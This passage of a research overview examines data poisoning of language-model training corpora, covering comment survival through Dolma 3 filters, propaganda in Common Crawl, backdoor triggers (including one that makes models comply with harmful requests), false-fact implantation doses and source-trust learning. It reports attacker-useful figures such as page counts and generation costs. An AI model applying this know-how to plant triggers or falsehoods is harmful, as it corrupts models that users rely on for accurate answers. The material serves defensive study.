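For the second factor, they replaced real comments in stored copies of the pages with short planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words per pair. They then ran the extraction tool that Dolma 3 uses, and the planted text remained in 71.9% of cases. They also posted comments on private test installations of WordPress, the most common comment platform, and confirmed that the text appeared in the page code that a crawler would collect.

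The third factor, 5.5%, is the product of three pass rates: 28.8% of pages passed the simple rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality threshold. Document-level deduplication made no difference, since adding a comment to a page doesn't make the page a copy of another.

Filtering removes by far the most, but not because it detects planted comments. Pages with their original comments survived at a rate of 7.2%, which was not significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. More than half of the losses at the language stage occur because Dolma 3 is an English corpus, so an attacker who posted only on English pages would avoid them. If the other filters treated English pages like the rest, about 14% of the pages with captured comments would then survive.

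Graf's team also tried to improve the comments' odds of survival by having a language model revise them over several rounds, telling it which earlier ones had survived. Survival did not rise significantly, probably because the surrounding page decides the outcome and the wording makes little difference. This is only partly reassuring, since it suggests that clumsy comments survive almost as often as polished ones.

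The 0.13% figure is the chance that a randomly chosen page has comments and that a comment planted there would reach the corpus. Graf and colleagues point out that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of documents in the Dolma 3 pool, which is 0.067%. To poison 0.13% of pages, an attacker would have to post successfully on every page with comments in Common Crawl.

A smaller campaign might aim for 250 documents, the number in Souly's backdoor experiments. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to consider roughly 190,000 random pages to get that many into the corpus. But most of those pages have no comments, and an attacker would skip them. Counting only pages where a comment has appeared, the number is 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300, which automated posting could easily handle.

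The first factor is probably too high because it counts every page with a comment system, including those that require an account. In a larger count in the same study, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23%, let people post without one. If the attacker could use only these pages, the overall estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Requiring an account does little to stop a determined spammer, so the true figure may be between the two estimates. Moderators and spam filters would lower it further. For good ethical reasons, the researchers examined stored pages instead of posting on real sites, so they could not measure how many comments site owners would delete or never publish.

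The other factors in the estimate are specific to one pipeline. The estimate would be close to zero for a developer who strips out comments before extraction, and higher for one with looser filters. Graf and colleagues also acknowledge that the large commercial developers may run their own crawlers, which may visit different pages at different intervals. The estimate is best taken as evidence that comments can get through a serious, modern set of filters in numbers useful to an attacker, not as the odds for any particular chatbot.

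Online advertisements are useless for getting text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of respectable sites at once. Graf's team found more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, of which 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. The advertisement arrives only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript, the code that many sites use to load content, and Common Crawl doesn't run it.

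The team then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run such code. Most advertisements loaded, but three-quarters sat in sealed frames that keep their contents separate from the page's text. About 5.6% of the slots contained text, but it was all automatic topic links and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. The study covered only automatically placed advertisements and left out articles that a company pays a newspaper to print, which are ordinary text on the page.

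### Propaganda found in Common Crawl

The same technical accident has protected models from one real propaganda operation. In its audit of Common Crawl, published in April 2026, DFRLab looked for pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that pass off state media content as independent news. The crawler had visited many of the firms' sites, but the copies DFRLab checked contained no article text because the pages load it with JavaScript.

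The Pravda network's English-language site publishes a sitemap that lists its articles for crawlers. Common Crawl held only 37 of those articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler probably began to treat the domain as more valuable, which would fit Lindahl's remark that it follows sitemaps only for important domains. Each Common Crawl release contains roughly two billion pages, so 40,000 is a tiny share of the whole, but it could be a large share of the text on a minor subject that the network writes about often.

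Pages in the archive must still be selected for a training corpus. Dolma 3 stops at the end of 2024, so Olmo 3 could have been trained on pages from at most the first few weeks of this growth on the English site. DFRLab's count of Pravda pages shows what is available to developers who use newer crawls, but it is not enough to support DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised".

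DFRLab tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been trained on propaganda. It used the version without post-training, which continues any text it receives. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of a known article and checked whether it wrote the rest. They had to use older material because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

In one test, researchers used a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. In another test, they used Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a Russian operation called Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages in 2023, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce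 any of the site's articles.

DFRLab concludes that being in Common Crawl is not enough to get a text into a model. Meta does its own deduplication, filtering and quality scoring, and may have removed the Doppelgänger pages, but the test can't establish that it did. Models usually recite only text that appeared many times in their training data, so a model could train on an article once and be unable to recite it. The article could still slightly raise the probability the model assigns to a claim that other articles repeat.

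The RT result is better evidence, since a model is unlikely to produce a long article almost verbatim unless the text was in its training data. But a popular story from a large outlet appears on many sites, so the result doesn't show which copy the model learned from. The same problem affects a press release for a Chinese state television documentary, which the model also completed. DFRLab links the release to Glassbridge sites, where press releases load without JavaScript, but a commercial news wire also carried it. Even if a model can recite an article, it may not repeat the article's claims when answering a question.

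The three cases suggest that whether text gets into a model depends heavily on ordinary publishing decisions. RT had an established site and many readers. Glassbridge had the wrong web design. DFRLab remarks that success often depends on chance.

### Checks aimed at content

Standard filters don't look for planted claims, so researchers have proposed checks that do. The simplest would treat comments separately from the article above them. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software could remove comments, or that developers could filter them more strictly. This would close the route they studied and lose only a modest amount of data, though some of that data would be useful knowledge from discussion pages. The Olmo developers valued such knowledge enough to turn Reddit comments into quiz questions.

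They also propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers can also weight whole sites, as TildeOpen's developers do with Russian state media. Deciding whom to trust is difficult. Carlini and colleagues call any such decision "ad-hoc at best" for an archive as varied as Common Crawl. They also cite other researchers' warning that filters tend to erase the experiences of marginalised groups. A rule that favours well-known publishers would strengthen established institutions, including governments with large news agencies, and weaken small sites that contradict them.

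Another proposal is to compare successive crawls of the same pages and flag pages where new comments have appeared. Common Crawl keeps its old releases, so this comparison is possible. The check would suit a sudden campaign on pages that had been quiet for years. On a busy discussion site, new comments arrive every day, so nearly all the flags would be false alarms. The check also could not identify a propaganda site that had published falsehoods from the start. Graf and colleagues have not tested any of these proposals.

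Carlini and colleagues also mention accepting something only if it appears on many different websites. This rule would exclude a page planted on a single site, but the attacker could respond by using more sites. The rule would also reject a true report that only one newspaper had printed.

None of these methods checks whether a claim is true. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., Nature Medicine, 2025) describes one that does, using a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The software breaks a passage into statements of this form, looks for each one in the graph, and flags the passage as possible misinformation if any statement has no match. In tests on the answers of language models, including some the researchers had poisoned, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

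The F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%. The two figures together imply that about one in five flags was a false alarm. That may be acceptable for a medical chatbot, where the software can attach a warning to a doubtful answer. Screening a corpus would be harder. Planted passages would be far rarer than in the test, so false alarms would probably far outnumber real finds. The software would also flag new discoveries until someone added them to the graph. Medicine is a favourable case because experts have already built large databases of agreed facts. A propagandist would choose a subject like last month's fighting in a war, which no comparable database covers.

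Outsiders know little about how far commercial developers use any of these checks. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had built its dataset, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 listed deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods but did not explain what the classifiers were meant to detect. This secrecy has some defensive value, because an attacker can test poisoned text against Dolma 3's published filters but not against private ones. It also means outsiders cannot work out the equivalent of Graf's second and third factors for the chatbots most people use.

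## How much planted text it takes to change a fact

The figure of 250 documents, used above as a target for planted comments, comes from an experiment on backdoors that did not test changing a fact. Souly and colleagues tested whether a poisoner needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. Their result is a good guide to how much text it takes to teach a model something that no other text contradicts. But other pages usually contradict a false claim about a real subject, and the amount of planted text needed then depends on how many such pages there are.

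### The 250-document experiment

The team pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times.

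Each poisoned document started like an ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended in several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal prose otherwise. To test this, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the continuations' perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken.

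No model acquired the backdoor reliably from 100 poisoned documents, but every size did from 250, with perplexity rising by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest at its standard corpus size. Despite the higher share, the smallest model acquired the backdoor later and more weakly than the others in the charts that Anthropic published with its summary.

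A second set of experiments used a subtler backdoor, a switch from English to German, in a partly trained model from the open Pythia series. Souly's team varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had processed. A model adjusts its weights once per batch of training text, and the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. If so, Anthropic may be too quick to say that an attacker guaranteed to get one web page into the training data could simply make the page bigger.

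The team also poisoned post-training data, using a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. But the added examples were ordinary harmless instructions, so none contradicted the poisoned examples by showing the model refusing a harmful request that contained the trigger.

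Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for models larger than those in the study. It also notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or get around safety training than to produce gibberish. The experiments didn't test factual belief, so they don't support the wider use that DFRLab and others make of the figure.

### Why a trigger differs from a fact

In Souly's corpora, only random tokens followed the trigger, and that stays true even if the corpus becomes twenty times larger. The attacker therefore only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the pattern.

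A planted fact competes with every true statement of it. Suppose F documents give the false answer to some question and T documents give the true one. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the false answer with probability

q = F / (F + T).

Take 250 false documents. If 10,000 others state the truth, q is 250 / 10,250, or 2.4%. If only 20 others do, q is 250 / 270, or 93%. Solving for F gives the number of false documents that an attacker needs for a chosen q:

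F = T · q / (1 − q).

| True documents on the fact | Share of the false answer with 250 false documents | False documents for a 50% share | False documents for a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93% | 20 | 180 |
| 250 | 50% | 250 | 2,250 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 10,000 | 90,000 |

On this view, the effect of planted documents depends on their share of the documents that answer the same question, and the rest of the corpus is irrelevant. This partly resolves the dispute over whether their number or their share of the whole corpus matters. A bigger corpus still protects a well-known fact, because the extra pages include more true statements of it, but it does little for a fact that hardly anyone writes about.

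This is a simplified baseline to test against experiments. It treats all documents alike, although one may state a fact five times and another may mention it in passing. It ignores the order of documents in training. It also sets no minimum number of documents, so one false document against no true ones gets a share of 100%, even though a model is unlikely to retain a claim from one exposure.

### Experiments that mix true and false text

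The cleanest test of the baseline uses mathematics. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. The main measure is the probability of the correct solution as a share of the total probability of that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. If each problem appears with one correct and one incorrect solution, a model that reproduces the frequencies in the corpus scores 50%.

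When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, models tended to prefer whichever solution was more common in the training data. When correct and false solutions were equally common, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct one 48.8% of the probability in one corpus and 50.1% in another. When the false rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. At 80%, it preferred the false solution in 90% of them.

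Errors that varied at random did less damage than the baseline predicts. With four different errors for every correct solution, the trained models gave the correct one 36.1%, while a frequency-matching model would give it 20%. A propaganda campaign that repeats one version of a story is more like the single false rule than like random errors. The comparison is limited because a false rule covers thousands of problems, while a false date concerns one event. Krestnikov also makes no claims about commercial models.

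Tian and Rizoiu worked with real facts and with models that had already finished pretraining. Their training set had 465 statements of the true capital for each of 43 countries. For each of 11 of those countries, they added either 500 or 1,000 statements naming a false capital. With 500, false statements made up 52% of the statements about the country's capital, and each of two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in three training runs). With 1,000, the share was 68%, and both models preferred the false capital every time.

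These results fit the idea that a model gives whichever answer appears more often in its training text. When the split is nearly even, the outcome varies from fact to fact, but at two to one it is consistent. The baseline fits this pattern only if we count just the new text. The true capitals had presumably appeared far more than 465 times in the pretraining data, yet this earlier evidence gave little protection. So a well-known fact can be vulnerable if a developer later trains the model on a narrow collection in which false statements outnumber true ones.

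The doses were also far larger than any outsider could achieve in a web corpus. False statements made up about 21% of the training tokens at the lower dose and 35% at the higher. Even so, the falsehoods barely affected scores on general tests. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on false capitals lost 4.4 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That was only 0.3 points more than a copy trained on true capitals lost, a difference that could easily be chance.

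Churina and colleagues varied the proportion of false text more widely, for 52 facts in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They wrote a true and a false version of each fact in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts, and continued pretraining on these texts alone. Their poison rate is the share of these texts that were false, so it is comparable to q in the formula, not to a share of a web corpus.

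The abstract of their paper reports that poison rates of 50–100% flipped more than 55% of answers. The results section gives a lower figure for the bottom of that range:

| Poison rate | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

At every rate, roughly 30% of answers matched neither version. Without those answers, the false version's share was about 10%, 43% and 85%, again not far from the baseline. These are averages over many facts, so they don't show that the model's preference on any one fact followed the same pattern.

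The proportion of wrong preferences tended to stay level for long stretches of training and then rise quickly. Churina and colleagues conclude that a false association can remain latent until exposure passes a threshold. But part of the abruptness may come from their measure. They scored each preference as right or wrong, so if a model's preference for the true claim weakened steadily, the score would change only when the model began to prefer the false one.

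When all the text was false, the change became visible after about 1,000 training steps. The researchers estimated this at around 100,000 tokens, but based on the batch size in their appendix, it could be up to a million. Either amount is small, and a developer who checks only whether answers are still correct may get no warning before the answers change.

No study from 2026 seems to pretrain a model from scratch on ordinary web text while varying how many documents state a real fact correctly and how many state it falsely. Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted false answers during pretraining but set the amount as a percentage of the whole corpus. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) continued pretraining on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had biographies that disagreed about a university or employer. It mainly studies how the network handles such conflicts internally. So for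 pretraining on the web, the baseline is a reasonable first estimate with only indirect support.

### How much text a model needs to learn the claim at all

Even when planted text outnumbers the truth, there must be enough of it for the model to learn the false claim. Slocum and colleagues looked for the minimum by training a finished 70-billion-parameter model on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 generated documents about one false claim, mixed with ordinary web text. The model typically began to adopt the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, it usually gave the false answer to direct questions about the more plausible claims. More documents kept increasing its acceptance of claims that contradict basic science.

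This is 8 to 40 times the number of documents in the backdoor experiment. Slocum's documents were shorter, so the ratio in tokens is only about 2 to 12. The comparison is loose because the backdoor experiment poisoned pretraining, while Slocum's retrained a finished model. But it gives no reason to think that 250 documents would be enough to instill a detailed false belief, even without competing text in the same training run.

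Success depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to the model before training. The probability the model gave to the false version at that point explained about 60% of the variation in success on most of the tests. For plausible claims, using far fewer different documents and repeating them more often worked just as well. Variety did help with implausible claims. When the researchers cut the number of different documents about one such claim from 40,000 to 2,000 but kept the amount of training the same, the share of answers that followed the claim fell from 80% to 50%.

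Writing the text is cheap. A set of 40,000 documents cost Slocum and colleagues between $16 and $80, depending on the model that wrote it. Getting text into a corpus is harder. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to post on about 250,000 pages to place 10,000 comments.

The medical study by Alber and colleagues, whose fact-checking software the previous section described, found harm at a much lower poison rate, 0.001% of training tokens. Tian and Rizoiu note that it measured harm through blinded clinical review, in which medical reviewers assessed the models' passages without knowing which model wrote each one. This is closer to real use than comparing two probabilities, because a patient or doctor would see a whole passage.

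The percentage makes the amount of planted text look smaller than it was. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 10 million tokens, which is more than Slocum's team needed for most of their claims. Because most of a general corpus has nothing to do with medicine, misinformation must have made up a far larger share of the text on the poisoned subjects. The outcome also differs from a changed belief, because a model may write harmful passages more often without consistently preferring the false answer to any one question. The study is good evidence that a small fraction of bad text can make a model's medical writing more dangerous, but it doesn't show how many documents would reverse a particular medical fact.

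Some claims take much less text. In their bushfire experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used 100 false passages, which made up 1.76% of the tokens in a short run of further training. When they used only 25 passages, or 0.44%, the one model they trained on that amount asserted arson arrests in 6 of 12 answers, compared with 1 of 12 for each of the two control models. A single run can't establish the minimum amount needed, but the result is plausible, since the model probably knew little about police action in one Australian state.

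A follow-up tested which part of the story the models had learned. Police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires and had taken some form of legal action against 183. The researchers wrote passages that gave one of these numbers and described either charges or arrests for arson. Models trained on the arrest passages asserted arson arrests in 58% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% when they gave 183. Models trained on the charge passages never asserted arson arrests. An attacker could therefore plant a misleading account in which every figure is correct.

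### Which facts are exposed

A small attacker has little chance of reversing a fact like the capital of France through web text alone. Thousands of pages state it, and the attacker would need a comparable number of false pages to get through filtering. Far fewer would be needed to change a fact that appears on only 20 pages, such as who founded a small company or what a local official said at a meeting.

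Rarity can also work against the attacker. Churina and colleagues found that concrete, common facts shifted most and that specialised or dated ones shifted less. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* found much the same for rarely seen entities. Churina's experiment used the same proportion of false text for common and rare facts, which removed the advantage an attacker would have on the web, where rare facts have fewer true pages. The result suggests that models are slower to learn anything new about an unfamiliar subject, including a falsehood. Thirty planted pages about a village mayor might outnumber the true ones and still be too few to have a lasting effect.

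Recent events are vulnerable to poisoning because few accurate pages about them exist by the time of the crawl. The model may also already favour the false version. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising events that happened after the models' training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and trained models on versions in which those events had not happened. Even before this training, the models tended to favour the false versions because the real events were so unlikely. Denying a surprising event may therefore take less planted text than inventing one. The attacker's advantage should shrink as each new corpus includes more accurate pages.

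Smaller languages are vulnerable because true statements in English only partly protect them. Suppose that 10,000 English documents and 20 documents in a smaller language state a fact correctly, and an attacker plants 250 false documents in the smaller language. Gaber and colleagues measured a transfer rate between languages of 5.9% in their larger model. At that rate, the English documents count as 590 documents in the smaller language, and the baseline gives the false answer a share of 250 / (250 + 20 + 590), or 29%. At the small model's rate of 0.9%, they count as only 90, and the false answer's share rises to 69%. If the question were asked in English, the same planted documents would give the false answer a share of well under 1%.

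These numbers are only illustrative, since other language pairs may behave differently from the one Gaber's team tested. Churina and colleagues also saw weak transfer between English and Russian. As they trained models on false English text, correct answers became less common in both languages. The models increasingly gave the planted answer in English, but in Russian they more often gave an answer that was neither the correct one nor the planted one.

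## Whether models cross-check what they read in training

If language models cross-checked their training text, an isolated falsehood would do little harm, because the rest of the corpus would count against it. People use "cross-checking" for three different processes. A developer may compare documents with a trusted reference before training, as the medical knowledge-graph screen does. A model may learn to favour whichever answer appears more often in its corpus. Or a chatbot may weigh several passages that a search system has added to its input.

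A model can compare passages directly only when they are in its input together. In pretraining, each update to the weights depends on the current batch of text and the current weights. If one page dates a mayor's resignation to March and another, ten billion tokens later, dates it to May, training doesn't compare the pages directly. It makes each date more probable when it reaches the page that gives it. The result can look like cross-checking, because a claim on many pages becomes more probable than a claim on few. How well this works as a check depends on whether the model treats copies as separate evidence and whether it learns more from some sources than from others.

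### What agreement between sources is worth

Suppose a source is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no claims. It will say yes with probability 0.8 if the true answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no, so a "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If five such sources all say yes and make their mistakes independently, they multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which raises confidence from 50% to 99.9%. If four of the five copied the fifth, the odds rise only by a factor of 4, and confidence should stop at 80%.

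A learner that counts copies as independent reports can become confident of the wrong answer. Suppose two reporters independently confirm a claim, while four websites carry the same report denying it. If the odds start even and each independent report shifts them by a factor of 4, two confirmations and one denial give odds of 4² / 4, or 4 to 1 in favour of the claim. Counting all six reports as independent gives 4⁴ / 4², or 16 to 1 against it.

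The accuracy of sources also matters more than the number of sources. Ten independent sources that are each right 55% of the time multiply the odds by only about 7, while two that are each right 80% of the time multiply them by 16.

The baseline in the previous section, where a model's answer follows the ratio of false to true documents, leaves out both points. It gives a thousand rewrites of one false report the same weight as a thousand independent reports.

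### How truth discovery detects copying

Database researchers met this problem when they tried to merge information from websites that disagreed. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives examples of false reports that spread from site to site, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs. The field's methods for finding the true value are known as truth discovery.

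One early method, TruthFinder, published by Yin and colleagues in 2008, jointly estimates the reliability of websites and the truth of their claims. A claim scores highly if reliable sites make it, and a site scores highly if its claims do. The method starts with a guess and recalculates both sets of scores until they settle, so nobody has to supply the right answers in advance.

Copying can mislead a procedure like this. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) illustrates the danger with five sites that list where five computer scientists work. Site A is always right. Sites D and E copied from C, with occasional errors.

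| Researcher | Site A (correct) | Site B | Site C | Site D | Site E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
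| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. Estimating reliability from that vote gives the wrong answers from C and D even more weight, because those two agree with the majority most often and therefore look the most accurate.

Dong and colleagues detect copying through shared mistakes. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Two careful sites will often agree because both are right, but they will seldom make the same mistake by chance. Let ε be the probability that a site's own answer is wrong, n the number of possible false answers, and c the probability that a copier took a given answer from the other site. Rearranging their formula shows how each observation changes the odds that one site copied from the other:

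- a shared true answer multiplies them by (1 − ε + cε) / (1 − ε);
- a shared false answer multiplies them by (cn + ε − cε) / ε;
- a disagreement multiplies them by 1 − c.

With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, the three factors are 1.2, 40.2 and 0.2. If the initial probability of copying is 10%, ten shared true answers raise it to 41%, while two shared errors alone raise it to 99.4%.

The method then reduces the copier's vote. A site known to have copied from one other site would count for 1 − c, or 0.2 of a vote here, since it may have found some answers for itself. In the example, ignoring D and E corrects the answers for DeWitt and Halevy. It leaves a three-way tie on Carey, and A's better record on the other questions breaks the tie. Detecting copying requires knowing which answers are false, and vice versa, so the software alternates between the two until the results stop changing.

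This approach compares claims and ignores wording, so it could help anyone screening a training corpus catch rewrites that deduplication misses. But it needs many sites to answer the same questions in a comparable form, and a corpus consists mostly of prose. Dong and colleagues also restrict it to facts that rarely change. They assume that an independent site is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one, which may not hold where nearly all the original reporting is wrong. Popular misconceptions are also a problem because honest sites share them, although one extension of the method allows some errors to be more common than others.

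It is also hard to tell how well such methods work. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compared twelve of them and found that evaluating them against a small set of known answers gives biased results. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues, who built a truth-discovery tool called VERA, concluded that no single method suits every case on the open web. They single out crises, when only a few observers can report at first, as especially difficult. Dolma 3's published pipeline includes no truth-discovery step.

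### Whether training itself favours the truth

Even without tracking sources, a model might favour true statements because they fit together better than false ones. Krestnikov tested this with the mathematical problems from the previous section. Correct and incorrect solutions were equally common, so a model that only matched frequencies would score 50%.

When the errors were scattered at random, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, and models trained on a separately built corpus gave it 59.4%. This advantage disappeared when the errors followed one false rule. In the main corpus, the correct solution's share fell slightly below half only because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the correct solution's share was 49.3%.

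Model size made little difference. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters preferred the correct solution in 54.5–56.8% of comparisons with scattered errors, and in 49.3–50.7% of comparisons with errors that followed a consistent rule. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mixture of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in only 45.9–48.7% of comparisons.

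The difference also appears in what the models write. At 86 million parameters, a model trained with scattered errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, while one trained with consistent errors solved 35.5%. This is partly because scattered errors split the probability of error among many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most likely one even if its own probability is no higher.

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A model that predicts text well has in effect found a short description of it. One correct rule covers thousands of solutions, while random errors must be memorised one by one, so a model under pressure to compress should prefer the correct rule. In the latest version of the paper, Krestnikov keeps this idea as a motivation but withdraws the evidence for it.

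The flaw was comparing the correct solution with only one false one. If a problem has one correct solution and ten equally common wrong ones, and half of the training examples are correct, a model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any single wrong one, even though the model does not favour the truth.

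Two experiments had this flaw. In one, Krestnikov raised the number of competing false rules from one to two, and the models' preference for the correct solution in one-to-one comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, but its share against all the false solutions stayed at about 48%. In the other, a false rule relied on a table of up to 64 constants, which made it longer to describe. As the table grew, the correct solution's share against the one false answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against every answer the rule could have produced fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

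Krestnikov therefore withdraws three claims. The first is that models reject a false system more strongly the longer its description is. The second is that models actively favour consistent errors over the truth, which was an effect of shorter solutions. The third is that the preference for correct answers appears at every model size, since models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no such preference in the main corpus.

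Whether the model could predict the error did matter. In a further experiment, wrong answers came from a list of about 17 possibilities per problem. The correct answer got more than half of the probability when the wrong one was chosen at random, but only 43–45% when the choice depended on one visible digit, which let the model learn which error to expect. The 474-million-parameter model still favoured the correct answer over the false one used in training, giving it 65.1% of the probability when only those two were compared. Krestnikov can't tell whether the models moved towards the false system or just became less certain of the correct answer.

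In one exception, a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem lost slightly to the correct one, for reasons that remain unclear. Still, the experiments don't support the hope that training will reject a falsehood because it is false. Scattered mistakes are somewhat less likely to be learned, but a poisoning campaign can avoid this disadvantage by repeating one story.

### Whether training teaches which sources to trust

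A model could do better than counting how often a claim appears if it learned which sources are reliable and absorbed more from them. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found signs that this can happen without training designed to produce it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about famous people under made-up aliases. Some training texts were definitions, which linked an alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers that used only the alias. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for a reliable and an unreliable source. Definitions from the reliable source always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, while those from the unreliable source never did. For example, if the reliable source said that xyz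 was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen".

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions and answers. Both sources were correct this time, but the model later answered questions about the aliases better when the previously reliable source had defined them. The two strings had no meaning of their own, so the difference must have come from the sources' earlier records. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the model had learned something about how to learn. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets it as an inference in which the model uses facts from earlier training to work out whether a source is reliable.

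The effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew both with model size and with how well the source string predicted accuracy. The model ignored the strings when each source was right half the time, but at 95% it relied more on the string than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers. It could therefore accept a false statement from a source with a good record, despite contrary evidence.

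This may not help much in practice. The data was all artificial, and the effect was small, depended on the order of words in the definitions, and weakened when the model processed more examples per adjustment of its weights. In one test, the model learned more from a source that was new to it than from the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. They found some evidence that training had made definitions from the reliable source push the weights in the same direction as the matching answers, but they had no conclusive explanation for the effect.

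"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training data. If most of the text on a subject is false, a model that learned this way would trust the sources that agreed with the falsehood. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could poison a model by appearing to support one another. An attacker might also build a good record with accurate articles before publishing a lie, though nobody has shown that this works in pretraining.

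Models also need some way to recognise a source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy, notes that developers usually train on documents with no record of where each one came from, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by style. A propaganda site can imitate the style of a news agency. *The SMeL Test* suggests labelling documents with their web address during pretraining.

Some experiments with labels are encouraging. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that mixing junk into the training data in one case cut the amount of useful knowledge a model stored by a factor of 20. Putting the same special token at the start of every useful document reduced the loss to a factor of 2. The token works like a web address such as wikipedia.org, and nobody has to tell the model that it marks good material. However, the useful documents were about subjects that came up often,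 and the junk didn't contradict them. The result shows that a label can keep junk from crowding out knowledge, but not that it can protect knowledge from false claims.

*MAPLE* (2026) trained models on news labelled with its origin to help them answer questions whose answers depend on the country. Including the labels in pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of supplying them with the question. Most of the useful information probably came from the web address, which often reveals the country and the outlet.

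At least one large released model was trained with labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes starting each pretraining example with a line that gives its type, language, subject area and source. At first the model was trained to predict this line as well as the text. Later in training, its predictions of the line were no longer scored, so the line served only to help it predict the text that followed. The stated reason for the labels was efficiency, since knowing what kind of text is coming makes the next token easier to predict. This limits how much labels can protect against poisoning, because a model can use a label to predict state propaganda better without learning to disbelieve it.

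Models can take up false claims even from training documents that say they are false. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to their training documents explaining that the text was synthetic and intended to make models believe something untrue. Another version listed which parts were false. The notices weakened the resulting beliefs only when the claims were egregious. Yet the models easily recognised that the documents were false when the researchers asked them directly whether the documents were trustworthy.

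A model may be able to judge a document and still learn from it as if it were true. A developer could use that ability by having a model assess each document before training, but this check would come from the developer rather than from training itself. The model doing the assessing would also have to work without a warning, since real planted text carries no notice that it is false.

### How models weigh sources in their input

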